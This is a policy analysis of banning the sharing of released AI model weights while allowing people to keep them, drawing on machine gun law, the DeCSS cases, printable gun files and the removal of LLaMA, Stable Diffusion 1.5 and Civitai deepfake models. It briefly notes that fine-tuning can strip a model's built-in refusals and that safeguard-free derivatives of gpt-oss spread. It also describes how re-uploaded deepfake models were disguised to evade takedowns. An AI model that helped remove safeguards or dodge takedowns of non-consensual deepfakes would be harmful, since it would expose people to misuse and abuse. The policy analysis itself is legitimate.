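# Banning the Distribution of Released AI Model Weights While Allowing Possession

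## What model weights are, and what separates sharing them from keeping them

An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called its *weights*. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model turns an input, such as a question, into the output its developer wants. Anyone with the weight files and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the files on their own servers and let the public use the model only through a website or an app. Others publish the files, so anyone can download and keep a copy.

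A government, rights holder or website that wants to limit a model after its release can forbid people to sell, share or publish the files but leave existing copies alone. It can also forbid keeping them. The milder rule is harder to apply to files than to guns, because a computer makes a copy whenever it sends a file somewhere, and often when it uses one.

### Open weights and the models people make from them

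Developers can release a model to different degrees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes a scale of release. It runs from models that outsiders cannot use, through chat apps and programming interfaces, to weights that anyone can download, and then to weights released with the training data and code and no limits on use. An *open-weight* model is one whose weights the developer has published for download, whatever the licence says. Calling these models "open source" would usually overstate their openness, because many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). The missing parts matter little to anyone trying to control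 a model, since the weights are what people need to run and change it.

A report by NTIA, the telecommunications agency within the US Commerce Department, required by a 2023 executive order, described three consequences of publishing a model's weights. Users can adapt the model to purposes the developer never planned for. The developer can no longer cut anyone off or see what they do. People can also run the model on their own or rented machines without sending data to the developer, which is useful both to a hospital with patient records and to someone with bad intentions. A common way to change a model is *fine-tuning*, which means training it further on new examples. Fine-tuning costs far less than training from scratch, and it can remove the refusals the developer built in, which is a major reason for wanting to limit a model after its release.

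Someone who changes or further trains a model's weights creates a *derivative model*. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, while American officials were debating limits on Chinese open-weight models. By October, Moonshot had made a derivative called K3.1 Pro. It did so by using much more computing in the later stages of K3's training, according to a company statement in The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The new model's weights were public by 5 November, when TechNode published *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

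*Quantisation*, which stores each weight with fewer bits, produces derivatives that are more troublesome for a regulator. It is much like rounding 3.14159 to 3.14. The file shrinks and its contents change, but the model works much as before, with some loss that depends on the task. A related conversion swaps one low-precision format for another. The chip maker NVIDIA has done this to most of K3's weights, according to the model card on Hugging Face, the main site where developers post such files. A rule that identified K3 by a *hash*, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if any bit of the file does, would miss NVIDIA's version.

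### File size, and the hardware to run a model

A model's file size is roughly the number of weights times the space each one takes. A model with 7 billion weights at 2 bytes (16 bits) each fills 14 GB, or 112 billion bits, which takes about 19 minutes to download over a 100 Mbit/s home connection.

Kimi K3 is at the other end of the range, with 2.8 trillion weights according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. Webster and Xu, in *Kimi's Tightrope*, put the whole package at 1.56 TB, or about 4.5 bits per weight. Downloading it over a 1 Gbit/s line takes about three and a half hours. Llama 3.1 405B, from the American company Meta, falls between the two. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives its size as 810 GB at 16 bits per weight and 405 GB at 8.

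| Model and precision | Size | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, 4 bits | 3.5 GB | 5 minutes | 28 seconds |
| 7 billion weights, 16 bits | 14 GB | 19 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 8 bits | 405 GB | 9 hours | 54 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 16 bits | 810 GB | 18 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Kimi K3, as published | 1.56 TB | 35 hours | 3.5 hours |

So an ordinary 2 TB drive can hold K3, one of the most capable open-weight models, but running it takes far more hardware. Solaiman and colleagues stress this difference between a model that is available and one that people can actually use. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the vLLM project, which makes software for running models, reports that K3 barely fits on a single DGX B300, a server with eight of NVIDIA's large AI chips, and that an operator using the B200 chip needs at least 16. K3 requires 32 of NVIDIA's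 older H100 chips, which would cost about $800,000, not including the servers, at the price of about $25,000 each that Solaiman and colleagues give.

People can also rent the hardware. The cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 rented H100s at $64 an hour, and had it working eleven minutes after launching the software. Renting therefore makes it easier to turn a stored copy of the weights into a working model than the hardware's purchase price suggests. For small models, the gap between having the weights and being able to run them nearly disappears. Solaiman and colleagues mention an 8-billion-weight model derived from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that runs on a personal computer. On enforcement, NTIA pointed out that large, heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, where the operator can be served with a legal demand.

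### The acts a rule can forbid

*Distribution* means any act that gives another person a copy of the weights. The first such act is *publishing*, when the developer releases the weights to the public, usually in a single act under a company's name. *Hosting for download* keeps the files available afterwards, and a handful of sites do most of it, chiefly Hugging Face. The code-hosting site GitHub argued in a comment to NTIA that wide availability depends on such platforms, because most things that people post online stay obscure by default. *Private transfer* is one person giving another a copy, by a link or on a drive, and it may leave no public trace.

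*Offering as a service* means that a company runs the model on its own machines and sells the answers, without giving customers the weights. A ban on distribution alone would not cover this, even though it may be how most people use a model as large as K3. Such services are also easy to detect, because sellers have to advertise. On the day of K3's release, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted seven providers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. Moonshot's licence lets anyone run K3 internally for free, but a firm that sells it as a service must make a separate deal with Moonshot once its group revenue passes $20 million a year.

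*Use* and *keeping* come after that. *Use* means running the model for one's own purposes. *Keeping*, or *possession*, means holding a copy under one's own control, on one's own machine or in rented storage, without giving it to others.

Lawmakers often stop short of banning possession, probably because of concerns about privacy, fairness and enforcement. To find a stored file, an official must search a private machine, which will also hold its owner's letters, photographs and bank statements. Someone who downloaded K3 in July 2026 did so with the developer's permission, and a ban on possession would make that person an offender just for keeping the file. A firm that had built a product on the model might reasonably ask for compensation. Enforcement would also be expensive and prove little, because the state does not know who has copies, and a person who deletes one cannot show that there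 are no others.

There are also arguments for banning possession. Police who find a forbidden file can seldom show who supplied it, and with a possession offence they don't have to. Every copy someone keeps could also be used to make more. Britain has banned possession of models made to produce child abuse images, which few people would claim to have for an innocent reason.

### The 1986 freeze on machine guns

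American law has frozen the civilian stock of machine guns, a comparison useful mostly for how it differs from banning the distribution of model weights while allowing possession. *Transfer and possession of machine guns*, a federal regulation in the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations), restates the statute, under which nobody outside government may transfer or possess a machine gun unless someone lawfully possessed that gun before 19 May 1986. The law therefore separates old guns from new ones, and owners of the old guns may sell them as well as keep them.

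The arrangement works for guns because the number of transferable machine guns cannot grow. Small Arms Review's *182,619* takes its title from the count of these guns in a November 2007 audit. SaysUncle's *NFRTR data*, a 2019 post on a personal blog, gives 175,977 and attributes the figure to a records request. This evidence is thin, and the two counts may have used different methods, but a fall of under 4 per cent is roughly what one would expect if a few guns are lost each year and none are added.

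Each gun can also be identified individually. *The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives' National Firearms Registration and Transfer Record*, a review by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, describes a registry that lists every weapon's serial number, its holder's name and address, and its history of transfers. Before receiving a registered gun, a new owner must apply to the bureau (ATF) and wait for approval, and once the sale goes through, the seller no longer has the gun.

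Each download of a model's weights adds another copy at almost no cost. Exact copies are identical, so no one can tell the copy a researcher lawfully saved in July from the one her neighbour took from her in December. A hash identifies the model rather than the individual copy, and any user can change the date on a file. The 1986 law's central exemption, for whatever people held before a given day, would therefore not work for weights, because nobody could identify which copies qualified.

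A legislature could instead require holders of weights to register, which would let it list them. An inspector can count a registered owner's guns to check whether any are gone, but can't check for shared weights the same way, because the holder still has the file after giving away copies.

### Acts between keeping and sharing

Most conduct falls plainly on one side of the line. Some does not, and whoever drafts the rule has to choose.

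When a user moves a file to a second machine, the computer writes a complete copy there and only then deletes the original, if the user wants it deleted. Running a large model creates more copies. For one multi-machine setup, *Kimi K3*, a vLLM deployment guide, tells operators to make the weights available inside every worker container, the isolated software environment in which each part of the system runs. If each new copy counted as distribution, the ban would forbid ordinary use. A more workable test is whether another *person* gains control of a copy.

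Cloud backup is a hard case for that test, because the file sits on someone else's disks and the provider's staff may or may not be able to read it. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has customers upload K3's weights to its storage before they run the model there. If that upload counted as a transfer to CoreWeave, hardly anyone without a data centre could run a copy of K3 that they were free to keep. Treating rented storage as the customer's own avoids that problem, but it leaves a gap, because the customer can make the folder public and so offer the file to anyone before any data has moved. A rule that allows cloud storage therefore has to consider who has permission to download the file, since an enforcer can learn very little from where the disk is.

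The law treats a company as one person, even if it employs ten thousand people. Suppose an engineer puts the weights on an internal server and forty colleagues each download a copy. If the company is the holder, it has distributed nothing. The answer is less clear when the copy goes to a subsidiary abroad or a contractor, or when an employee leaves with it on a laptop. Moonshot's lawyers faced a similar problem and solved it by counting the revenue of a licensee and its affiliates together. A distribution rule could likewise treat a corporate group as a single holder, but this would let a multinational spread the file freely across borders.

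Peer-to-peer downloading is the hardest case, because obtaining the file and supplying it are the same activity. BitTorrent, the best-known system, cuts a file into pieces, and each participant's program normally sends out the pieces it already has while it collects the rest. If a thousand people want the file and the publisher uploads only one full copy, the downloaders must supply the other 999 copies among themselves, so each uploads, on average, almost as much as they receive. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, and NTIA noted that the protocol is designed to evade control by any one party.

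Possibly none of the thousand downloaders intended to share anything. A ban on distribution that ignored intent would cover all of them, while one that required intent would excuse most, perhaps including those who left the program running for months. A compromise would be to penalise only people who keep uploading after their own download finishes. Even then, a defendant could argue that they sent no one a whole copy, only pieces, so the law would have to specify whether sending pieces counts as distribution.

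### Why released copies stay out

Bengio and colleagues conclude that once weights are public, there is no way to carry out a "wholesale rollback of all existing copies". NTIA had already written much the same, and Özcan and colleagues describe the problem as the lack of an "undo button". This conclusion follows from how files work and doesn't need an experiment to support it.

The conclusion means only that no authority can bring the number of copies to zero. In the same passage, Bengio and colleagues write that removing a model from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face significantly hinders many casual malicious users, while motivated ones can still find a copy that somebody stored or posted elsewhere. They don't estimate the size of either group, though the value of a distribution ban depends heavily on how many users are in each.

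Irreversibility is also not a reason to ban possession. A law against keeping the weights makes the remaining copies no easier to find than a law against sharing them does. It changes only the legal position of a holder whom the police happen to find.

Releasing weights is irreversible only for the model released. NTIA concluded that restrictions do most for models that developers have not yet widely released. On Moonshot's own coding benchmark, K3.1 Pro scores 61.2 per cent and K3 scores 55.95. K3's weights had been public for about three months when the company announced K3.1 Pro. If a government had blocked the release of K3.1 Pro's weights, people with K3 would have had a model that was falling behind newer ones. This would help a government worried about competition, where only the relative performance of models matters. It would do little for one worried about a particular dangerous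 ability, because an old copy keeps every ability it had at release.

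## DVD decryption code and printable gun files: earlier attempts to stop a file spreading

American courts and officials tried to stop published files from spreading long before anyone released the weights of a powerful AI model. In 1999 the film industry began a legal fight against a program that unlocked DVDs. In 2013 the federal government acted against files for printing guns, and several states later did the same. For most of this time the studios and officials pursued people who shared the files, not those who only kept them. In 2026 some states also began to pursue people who keep gun files.

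### DeCSS and the first takedown letters

Film studios scrambled their DVDs so that only a player with the right digital keys could show the film. The scrambling system, CSS, depended on player makers keeping those keys confidential, as their licences required. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online extracted the keys from a licensed player, according to *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. He apparently wanted to play DVDs on Linux, a free operating system that had no licensed player. His program, DeCSS, unscrambled a film and saved it as an ordinary file that the user could copy.

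DeCSS, the DVD decryption program, appeared online on 6 October 1999, and its source code followed about three weeks later. Between 4 and 23 November, film-industry lawyers sent 66 letters telling website operators and internet providers to take down the program and any links to it. About 25 of the 66 sites came down, according to the California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004). In late December DVD CCA, which licensed the DVD encryption system CSS, told a judge that it had found DeCSS or links to it on at least 118 web pages, in 11 American states and 11 countries. About 93 pages still carried the program or links to it.

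Roughly three in eight letters worked when DeCSS was less than two months old. According to the Second Circuit, hundreds of sites eventually posted the file, and the lawyers had to pursue them one by one. Someone trying to remove an AI model would start with far fewer sites.

Going to court also gave people a reason to make copies. After DVD CCA sued in California on 27 December, programmers tried to spread the code as widely as possible before the trial. Some handed out diskettes at the courthouse that supposedly held it. Others printed parts of it on T-shirts or ran contests for new ways to pass it on. DeCSS was short enough for this kind of protest. People protesting in the same way with Kimi K3 would need hard drives, and copying it would be slow, although a small quantised model would fit on a cheap memory stick.

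### The order against Eric Corley

In November 1999, Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted an article about DeCSS on the magazine's website and attached the program. He later said he included it because his readers would want to see the evidence. Eight film studios sued him in January 2000 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law that protects the digital locks on copyrighted works.

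Under the DMCA, nobody may make, import, offer to the public or otherwise "traffic" in a lock-breaking tool. A separate provision forbids breaking the lock. A person who had DeCSS on a hard drive but never ran it or passed it on broke neither rule.

The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, first ordered Corley to stop posting the program. Corley obeyed, but he kept links to other sites that had it and urged more sites to post it. In August 2000 Kaplan's final order banned the links too. He worried that a blanket ban would deter website owners from linking to any page that might contain DeCSS. He therefore required clear and convincing evidence that the person linking knew the program was on the other site, knew that offering it was illegal, and kept the link to spread it.

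On appeal, Corley compared a link to a newspaper printing the address of a shop that sells obscene books. The Second Circuit rejected the comparison because the authorities can act against a bookshop before it has sold many books, while a linked file can spread worldwide before anyone reacts. The court upheld the entire order in November 2001 but left open whether the test for links had to be as strict as Kaplan's.

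A ban on distributing model weights would raise the same question of whether posting a link counts as distribution. A BitTorrent download can start from a short link, and the person who posts the link need not have the model. If the law applied only to people who send the file, anyone could legally tell the public where to get a banned model.

Kaplan knew that DeCSS was already widely available, but he expected his order to deter others. He also thought easy copying strengthened the case for acting. He wrote that a publisher who found pirated books could once trace them to a printing press and shut it down, whereas everyone who received DeCSS could send out perfect copies. His evidence that the program had led to piracy was indirect, such as a rise in advertisements for pirated DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted his reasoning. It agreed that code can be speech, but held the order lawful because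 it dealt with what DeCSS made a computer do.

### The order against Andrew Bunner

In California, DVD CCA relied instead on trade secret law, arguing that CSS was a trade secret and that people who posted DeCSS were giving it away. In its complaint, it asked the judge to stop the defendants from using, copying, distributing or linking to the program. The judge's order of 21 January 2000 banned only posting, disclosing and distributing, so the defendants could keep their own copies. The order did not expressly ban use, and the judge refused to ban links, calling such a ban "overbroad and extremely burdensome".

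One defendant, Andrew Bunner, appealed. He had posted DeCSS for other Linux users and apparently took it down once DVD CCA sued. In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the Supreme Court of California held that the order did not violate his right to free speech, but only on the assumption that CSS was still a secret. One justice already thought the trade-secret claim had no merit. The court sent the case back to the appeal court to check the assumption. DVD CCA then tried to drop the case, but the appeal judges went ahead because the question could come up again. In February 2004 they ruled against DVD CCA.

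Under California law, information is a trade secret only if it is valuable because other people do not generally know it, and if its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. To keep its order, DVD CCA had to show that Bunner had probably disclosed such a secret. It also had to show that it would be harmed if he could post DeCSS during the case.

It could show neither. There was no evidence of when Bunner first posted the program, and his address did not appear on any of the 66 letters. By the first week of November, online magazines were already telling readers they could download DeCSS for free. If the information was public before Bunner posted it, he had disclosed no secret. Even if he had posted it early, it was public by the time of the order in January, so stopping him from posting it again would not have protected a secret.

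DVD CCA argued that Bunner knew or should have known that someone had obtained the keys improperly, and that he should not be excused because other people had spread them too. The trial judge had similarly reasoned that if posting a secret online ended its protection, thieves would have every reason to post secrets as fast and as widely as possible. This is a good objection, but accepting it would mean using a law about secrets to protect something that is no longer secret. According to a law firm's summary, DWW's *California appellate court rules DeCSS ban unlawful*, the appeal court found that the rapid republication, not the first posting, ended the secrecy. Information can therefore remain secret after appearing briefly on an obscure page.

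### Why availability sank only the trade-secret claim

Suppose a thousand websites already carry DeCSS and one more person posts it. Under the DMCA, that person has still offered the public a tool for breaking DVD encryption, because DeCSS works however many people have it. The existing copies affect only how much good a court order would do, and Kaplan thought it would do enough to justify one. Under trade-secret law, the existing copies undermine the claim itself, because the plaintiff has to prove that the information is secret.

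A ban on distributing a released AI model would have to work like the DMCA, because trade-secret law would not help a developer that had published the weights itself. A developer whose weights leaked would probably have a trade-secret claim against people who reposted them, but only until copies had spread widely.

The plaintiffs won in court, but the Second Circuit wrote in November 2001, 22 months after the first orders in New York and California, that DeCSS was still widely available. The plaintiffs in both cases had sued people who posted the program or linked to it, and neither court ordered anyone to delete a private copy. Kaplan's order did stop Corley from hosting it. The rulings do not include the most useful figure for judging a distribution ban, which is how many people stopped looking for the program once sites like his no longer carried it.

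### The printable pistol

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, published files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Anyone with a 3D printer could use them to make a working gun that has no serial number and police cannot trace, according to the latest appeal ruling on the company, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026).

Within days the State Department sent Defense Distributed a letter telling it to take the files down while officials worked out whether putting them online counted as exporting weapons data without a licence. The company complied, but by its own count people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days. That count may be too high, and some people may have downloaded the files more than once, but even a tenth of that number would have been far too many people for the department to trace. The letter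 dealt only with what the company published, and copies soon appeared on file-sharing sites.

Defense Distributed sued, and in 2018 the federal government settled and agreed to let it publish its gun files. The dispute continued, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general told the company to stop publishing gun files for use by people in the state by 1 August or face legal action. On 31 July a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement at the request of a group of states. The company took the files off its website and, from August to November, mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards.

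In November 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to distribute printable gun files "by any means, including the Internet" to anyone in the state who was not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The same law made it a crime for unlicensed people to print a gun. Someone in New Jersey who had downloaded the Liberator in 2013 could still keep the files, and would break this law only by printing from them or giving them to another unlicensed person in the state. The law resembles a ban on distributing model weights that allows possession, except that it also bans one use of the files.

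The company put its files back online in 2020 and began to screen visitors. It turns away people in New Jersey who have no federal firearms licence. It also turns away anyone outside the United States; federal export rules still cover gun files posted online. New Jersey's law changed whom the company would supply, but people in other states could still get the files.

### The appeal ruling of February 2026

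Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, began their challenge to New Jersey in 2018. The two sides have spent much of the time since arguing over whether a court in Texas or New Jersey should hear it. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, ruled against them.

The ruling left New Jersey's law in force, but the judges did not decide whether a state may ban files like the Liberator's. They held that the Constitution protects computer code as speech only when someone uses it to express something, not when the code is purely functional. The company did not explain in its complaint what its files were or what each one did. It listed files "concerning" the pistol alongside plain-text notes on gun law, which New Jersey's statute does not cover. The company lost because it had declined the lower court's offer to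 let it add details.

The company also argued that the law was too vague because a file that one programmer can use to print a gun may be useless to another. Krause rejected this argument because the law applies to files that can program a printer to make a gun or gun part, and a jury can decide from the evidence whether a file can do that. Defining a file by its function also covers altered copies, which a list of hashes would miss.

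A legislature could try the same with AI and ban weights that can perform some dangerous task. But testing a model would be harder than testing a gun file, because a model may perform the task only after fine-tuning, or only when someone words the request in the right way.

In April the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case, Knapp (2026) reported in *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*. In August Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the US Supreme Court to hear it, arguing that appeals courts now disagree about when the Constitution covers code. Josh C reported in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* that New Jersey had until 11 September to respond and that the justices had not yet agreed to hear the case. The 2018 law restricted distribution of the files but did not forbid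 possessing them, so the Third Circuit had no reason to rule on possession.

### State laws on keeping the files

New Jersey has since gone further with a 2026 law that forbids unlicensed people to possess digital instructions for printing guns, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *More States Restrict 3D-Printed Firearms*. Colorado, Maine, New York, Virginia and Washington also passed laws in 2026 on printed guns or guns without serial numbers, but not all of these laws concern files. Maine's, for example, requires serial numbers on privately made guns.

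As introduced, Colorado's House Bill 26-1144 made possessing printable gun files a crime only if the holder intended to make a prohibited item or to distribute the files so that someone else could, according to Thubron's *Colorado bill could criminalize possessing 3D gun files, not just printing them*. It also banned giving the files to unlicensed people in Colorado, even for free or from abroad. 3D Printing Industry's *New Colorado Bill to Ban 3D Printed Firearms Draws Lawsuit Threat* reported that a first offence would be a misdemeanour and a repeat offence a felony. Critics doubted that prosecutors could prove intent, and some feared that the bill would catch people who print costume props. A committee chair asked for amendments, so the final wording may differ.

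An intent test for possessing model weights has some appeal, because it would exempt a researcher who keeps a model to study it but could cover someone who keeps it to distribute. However, the best evidence that someone plans to share a file is usually that they have shared it before. A distribution ban would already punish that earlier sharing, so the possession offence would add little.

Homeland Security Newswire does not mention any requirement of intent in New Jersey's new law. If the law has none, a resident who downloaded the Liberator gun file in 2013 and forgot about it may now be breaking the law. Police would more likely use the law against someone they had already caught with a printed gun.

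Washington's law restricts distributing printable gun files as well as producing the guns, according to *3D Printed Weapons Keep Showing Up in Crime*. California has a civil ban on distributing the files to unlicensed people.

| Law or bill | Sharing gun files | Keeping gun files |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, 2018 | Crime if the recipient is in the state and unlicensed | Allowed |
| New Jersey, 2026 | 2018 offence, as above | Forbidden to unlicensed people |
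| Colorado bill, 2026, as introduced | Crime if the recipient is in the state and unlicensed | Crime only with intent to make a prohibited item or distribute the files |
| Washington, 2026 | Restricted | No ban reported |
| California, civil law | Unlawful if the recipient is unlicensed | No ban reported |

In 2026, California used its civil ban to sue two companies and three individuals, accusing them of giving away more than 150 designs. 3D Printing Industry's *From Download to Deadly* reports that an official had downloaded files from a California address without meeting any check. With an ordinary 3D printer and parts on general sale, investigators could download a design and make a working pistol in about eight and a half hours. The state accuses all the defendants of running the distribution network and is suing none of them merely for downloading a file.

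Someone who has a printable gun file can quickly make a gun from it, so keeping the file is more worrying than keeping the weights of Kimi K3. It is closer to keeping a small model that runs on a home computer.

It is hard to tell whether limits on the files have reduced the number of guns. Police in California recovered 26 "ghost guns" (homemade guns without serial numbers) in 2015. From 2021 to 2025 they recovered a yearly average of more than 11,000 ghost guns and conversion devices, which are parts that turn a gun into a machine gun. The later figure includes more than ghost guns, and people also build ghost guns from kits without any file, so the rise is weak evidence of whether a ban on sharing files works.

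### Blocking the printers instead

New York and California have turned to regulating the 3D printers that use the files. New York's law could force companies to sell printers with technology that blocks them from making guns. Lieb (2026), in *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*, called the approach unique because it targets the equipment and not the people who make the guns. California followed with its own law by October 2026. Udinmwen (2026), in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, reported that the law's main requirement cannot start until the standards body ASTM acts. The blocking technology might mistake ordinary machine parts for gun parts.

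Such a law doesn't depend on finding every copy of a file. For AI models, the nearest equivalent would be a rule for chips or for the data centres where large models run. But California exempts existing printers, so their owners can still print from files they already have. A similar exemption for existing computer hardware would let people continue running the small models they had kept.

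## Taking released models off hosting sites: LLaMA, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Civitai

Companies carried out the three best-known removals of AI models without court orders. In 2023, Meta tried to get its language model LLaMA taken offline after someone leaked it. In 2024, Runway deleted its copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. In 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, removed tens of thousands of models of real people, mainly because it needed a payment processor. The companies acted against hosted files and did not pursue people who had already downloaded them.

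### LLaMA, 2023

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. Within about a week, someone had shared the files through BitTorrent, where anyone could download them. James Vincent reported the leak in The Verge on 8 March 2023, in an article that NTIA later cited. The largest version had 65 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they fill about 130 GB, which takes about three hours to download over a 100 Mbit/s home connection.

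Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites that hosted copies of LLaMA, although it is unsettled whether weights can be copyrighted. BitTorrent has no central host to notify, because downloaders supply one another. Hugging Face told NTIA in a 2024 comment that anyone who wants to update or remove a model shared this way will often have to find other channels.

The effect of the notices is hard to judge because Meta soon stopped trying to keep its models private. In July 2023 it published Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use, and few people then had a reason to look for the leaked original. In the four months before that, the notices probably mattered most to companies, whose lawyers would have told them they had no licence. Hobbyists willing to use BitTorrent had little to fear from notices sent to websites.

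### Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2024

Runway kept the standard copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face until August 2024, when it deleted the repository, apparently without giving a public reason. The training data may have been a factor. In 2023 researchers reported child sexual abuse material in LAION, a collection of web images used to train many image generators. LAION's maintainers withdrew the collection, cleaned it and released it again (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*). Nobody could withdraw and clean every copy of a model already trained on it.

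The deletion barely affected supply. In early 2025, *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) put downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month. Runway had deleted its repository by then, so these downloads must have come from a copy that someone else had posted there. The number of people was certainly smaller, because a server may download the model again each time it starts, but even a tenth of that figure would be more than 300,000 people a month.

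They had a practical reason to keep it available. Most people who customise an image generator train an *adapter* rather than publish a whole new model. An adapter is a small add-on file that works only with a compatible base model. Wagner and Cetinic list the 30 adapters with the most downloads on Civitai in January 2025, and more than 20 of them are for Stable Diffusion 1.5. A newcomer could not have used those without the base model.

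Runway's deletion was also much weaker than a ban on distribution. The model's licence let people pass it on, so whoever reposted it probably broke no rule. The case shows how little a publisher achieves by withdrawing its own copy, but not what would happen if people could be punished for reposting it.

A host that wanted to remove a popular model completely would also have to look for its derivatives. After OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, hundreds of versions without its safeguards appeared, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*.

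### What Civitai hosted before its ban

Civitai opened in November 2022. To count its models made to depict real people, Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute collected data on every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". By December 2024 there were 34,439, with 14,908,183 downloads in total, an average of about 430 each. Wagner and Cetinic counted 33,804 adapters using Civitai's own "person of interest" flag instead of the uploaders' tags. The two totals are close enough to be believable, though both miss any model that nobody labelled.

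The Oxford researchers then checked a smaller group by hand. They took 15,349 models from Civitai and Hugging Face whose names included Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer image generator, and left out those that people seldom downloaded. They judged from names and descriptions that about 2,080 depicted identifiable people. Of these, 96 per cent depicted women. Civitai hosted 1,884 and Hugging Face 197, so a rule change at Civitai could affect nine-tenths of the deepfake models in the sample.

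The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they had to infer what the models were for. Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people, but an uploader could stay within the rules by advertising a model with innocent pictures. Uploaders had tagged 4,998 of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and 77 "nude".

Some uploaders said they needed only 20 pictures of a person to make an adapter. According to one tutorial, the process takes 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Someone who can't find a particular adapter can therefore make a replacement, but nobody could make a model like Kimi K3 at home. In this respect, takedowns are more useful against large models, because the public has no cheap way to replace them.

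### The ban of May 2025 and the re-uploads

Civitai tightened its rules in stages under pressure from payment companies. In April 2025 it banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped creators earning money from depictions of real people and made those depictions harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. On 22 May it announced it would remove every model and image of a real person, including fan art of Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones.

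Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) said the company had to make the change that week to continue talks with specialist payment partners. It also mentioned the Take It Down Act, an American law signed days earlier, and the EU's AI Act. The payment deadline explains the hurry better than the laws do. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, 404 Media expected the ban to hamper the making of non-consensual pornography, "at least temporarily". 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that a competing site, Tensor.Art, also limited celebrity and pornographic models under the same pressure.

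Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files. Volunteers on the chat service Discord had started saving models earlier in May, and they now worked faster, using a program that copied models to Hugging Face in batches. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported on the copied models.

The reporter worked from Wagner and Cetinic's spreadsheet of at least 50,000 models that Civitai had deleted. He looked these up on a separate website that the volunteers had built, which returned a link to a copy on Hugging Face when given a model's name, old address or hash. The copies had names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not have found them.

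At least one in ten of the deleted models was therefore back on a major host within about two months. The rest may have been on other sites or on people's own drives. Even so, the ban probably kept some casual users away, because they now had to know about the lookup site. That site led people to thousands of models stored elsewhere, so it falls under the same question about links that Judge Kaplan faced with DeCSS.

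Hugging Face left some of the models up for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025). Unclear rules may have contributed to the delay. 404 Media found nothing in Hugging Face's content policy that expressly forbade models of real people, and noted that someone might want a model of Vladimir Putin to mock him. But Hawkins and colleagues thought all the deepfake models they found on the site probably broke a clause against content published without the consent of the people represented.

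### Archives and host rules in 2026

By 2026, hosting sites had clearer written rules. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) compared the policies of seven sites that host image models, including Civitai and Hugging Face, and found that all seven prohibited or restricted deepfakes of real people. An eighth site, CivArchive, published no content policy or takedown procedure.

Wang and colleagues searched all eight sites with 99 keywords and used GPT-5 to classify the results by each model's description. As of 31 May 2026, they had found 23,947 models advertised for something that at least one of the sites restricts. The total counts different versions and copies separately. They use "harmful" broadly to describe these models, which include a great deal of ordinary pornography and many models of copyrighted characters. Two people checked a sample of 500 by hand and found that the classifier was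 right 90 per cent of the time.

CivArchive listed 8,318 of these models, and Civitai had already removed 997 of them. CivArchive mostly links to files on other sites, and in its upload guide it directs people to Hugging Face for storage. Wang and colleagues traced the Hugging Face links to 3,820 files, which 424 accounts had uploaded. Hugging Face could close all these accounts itself, whereas the film industry had to pursue hundreds of websites over DeCSS.

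It would first have to find them, though. About 80 per cent of the repositories had no description or an empty one, and Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report bad files. The volunteers had also made copies. Two repositories held the same 9,982 files, so deleting only one would have left all of them available in the other.

In the study, 62 per cent of the models that first appeared in April 2025 were on CivArchive. Most of these were dated 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. Wang and colleagues call this a mass migration, but the one-day jump could just as easily have come from the archive's operators importing a large batch. The number of new models on Civitai itself hardly changed, going from 451 in April to 446 in May.

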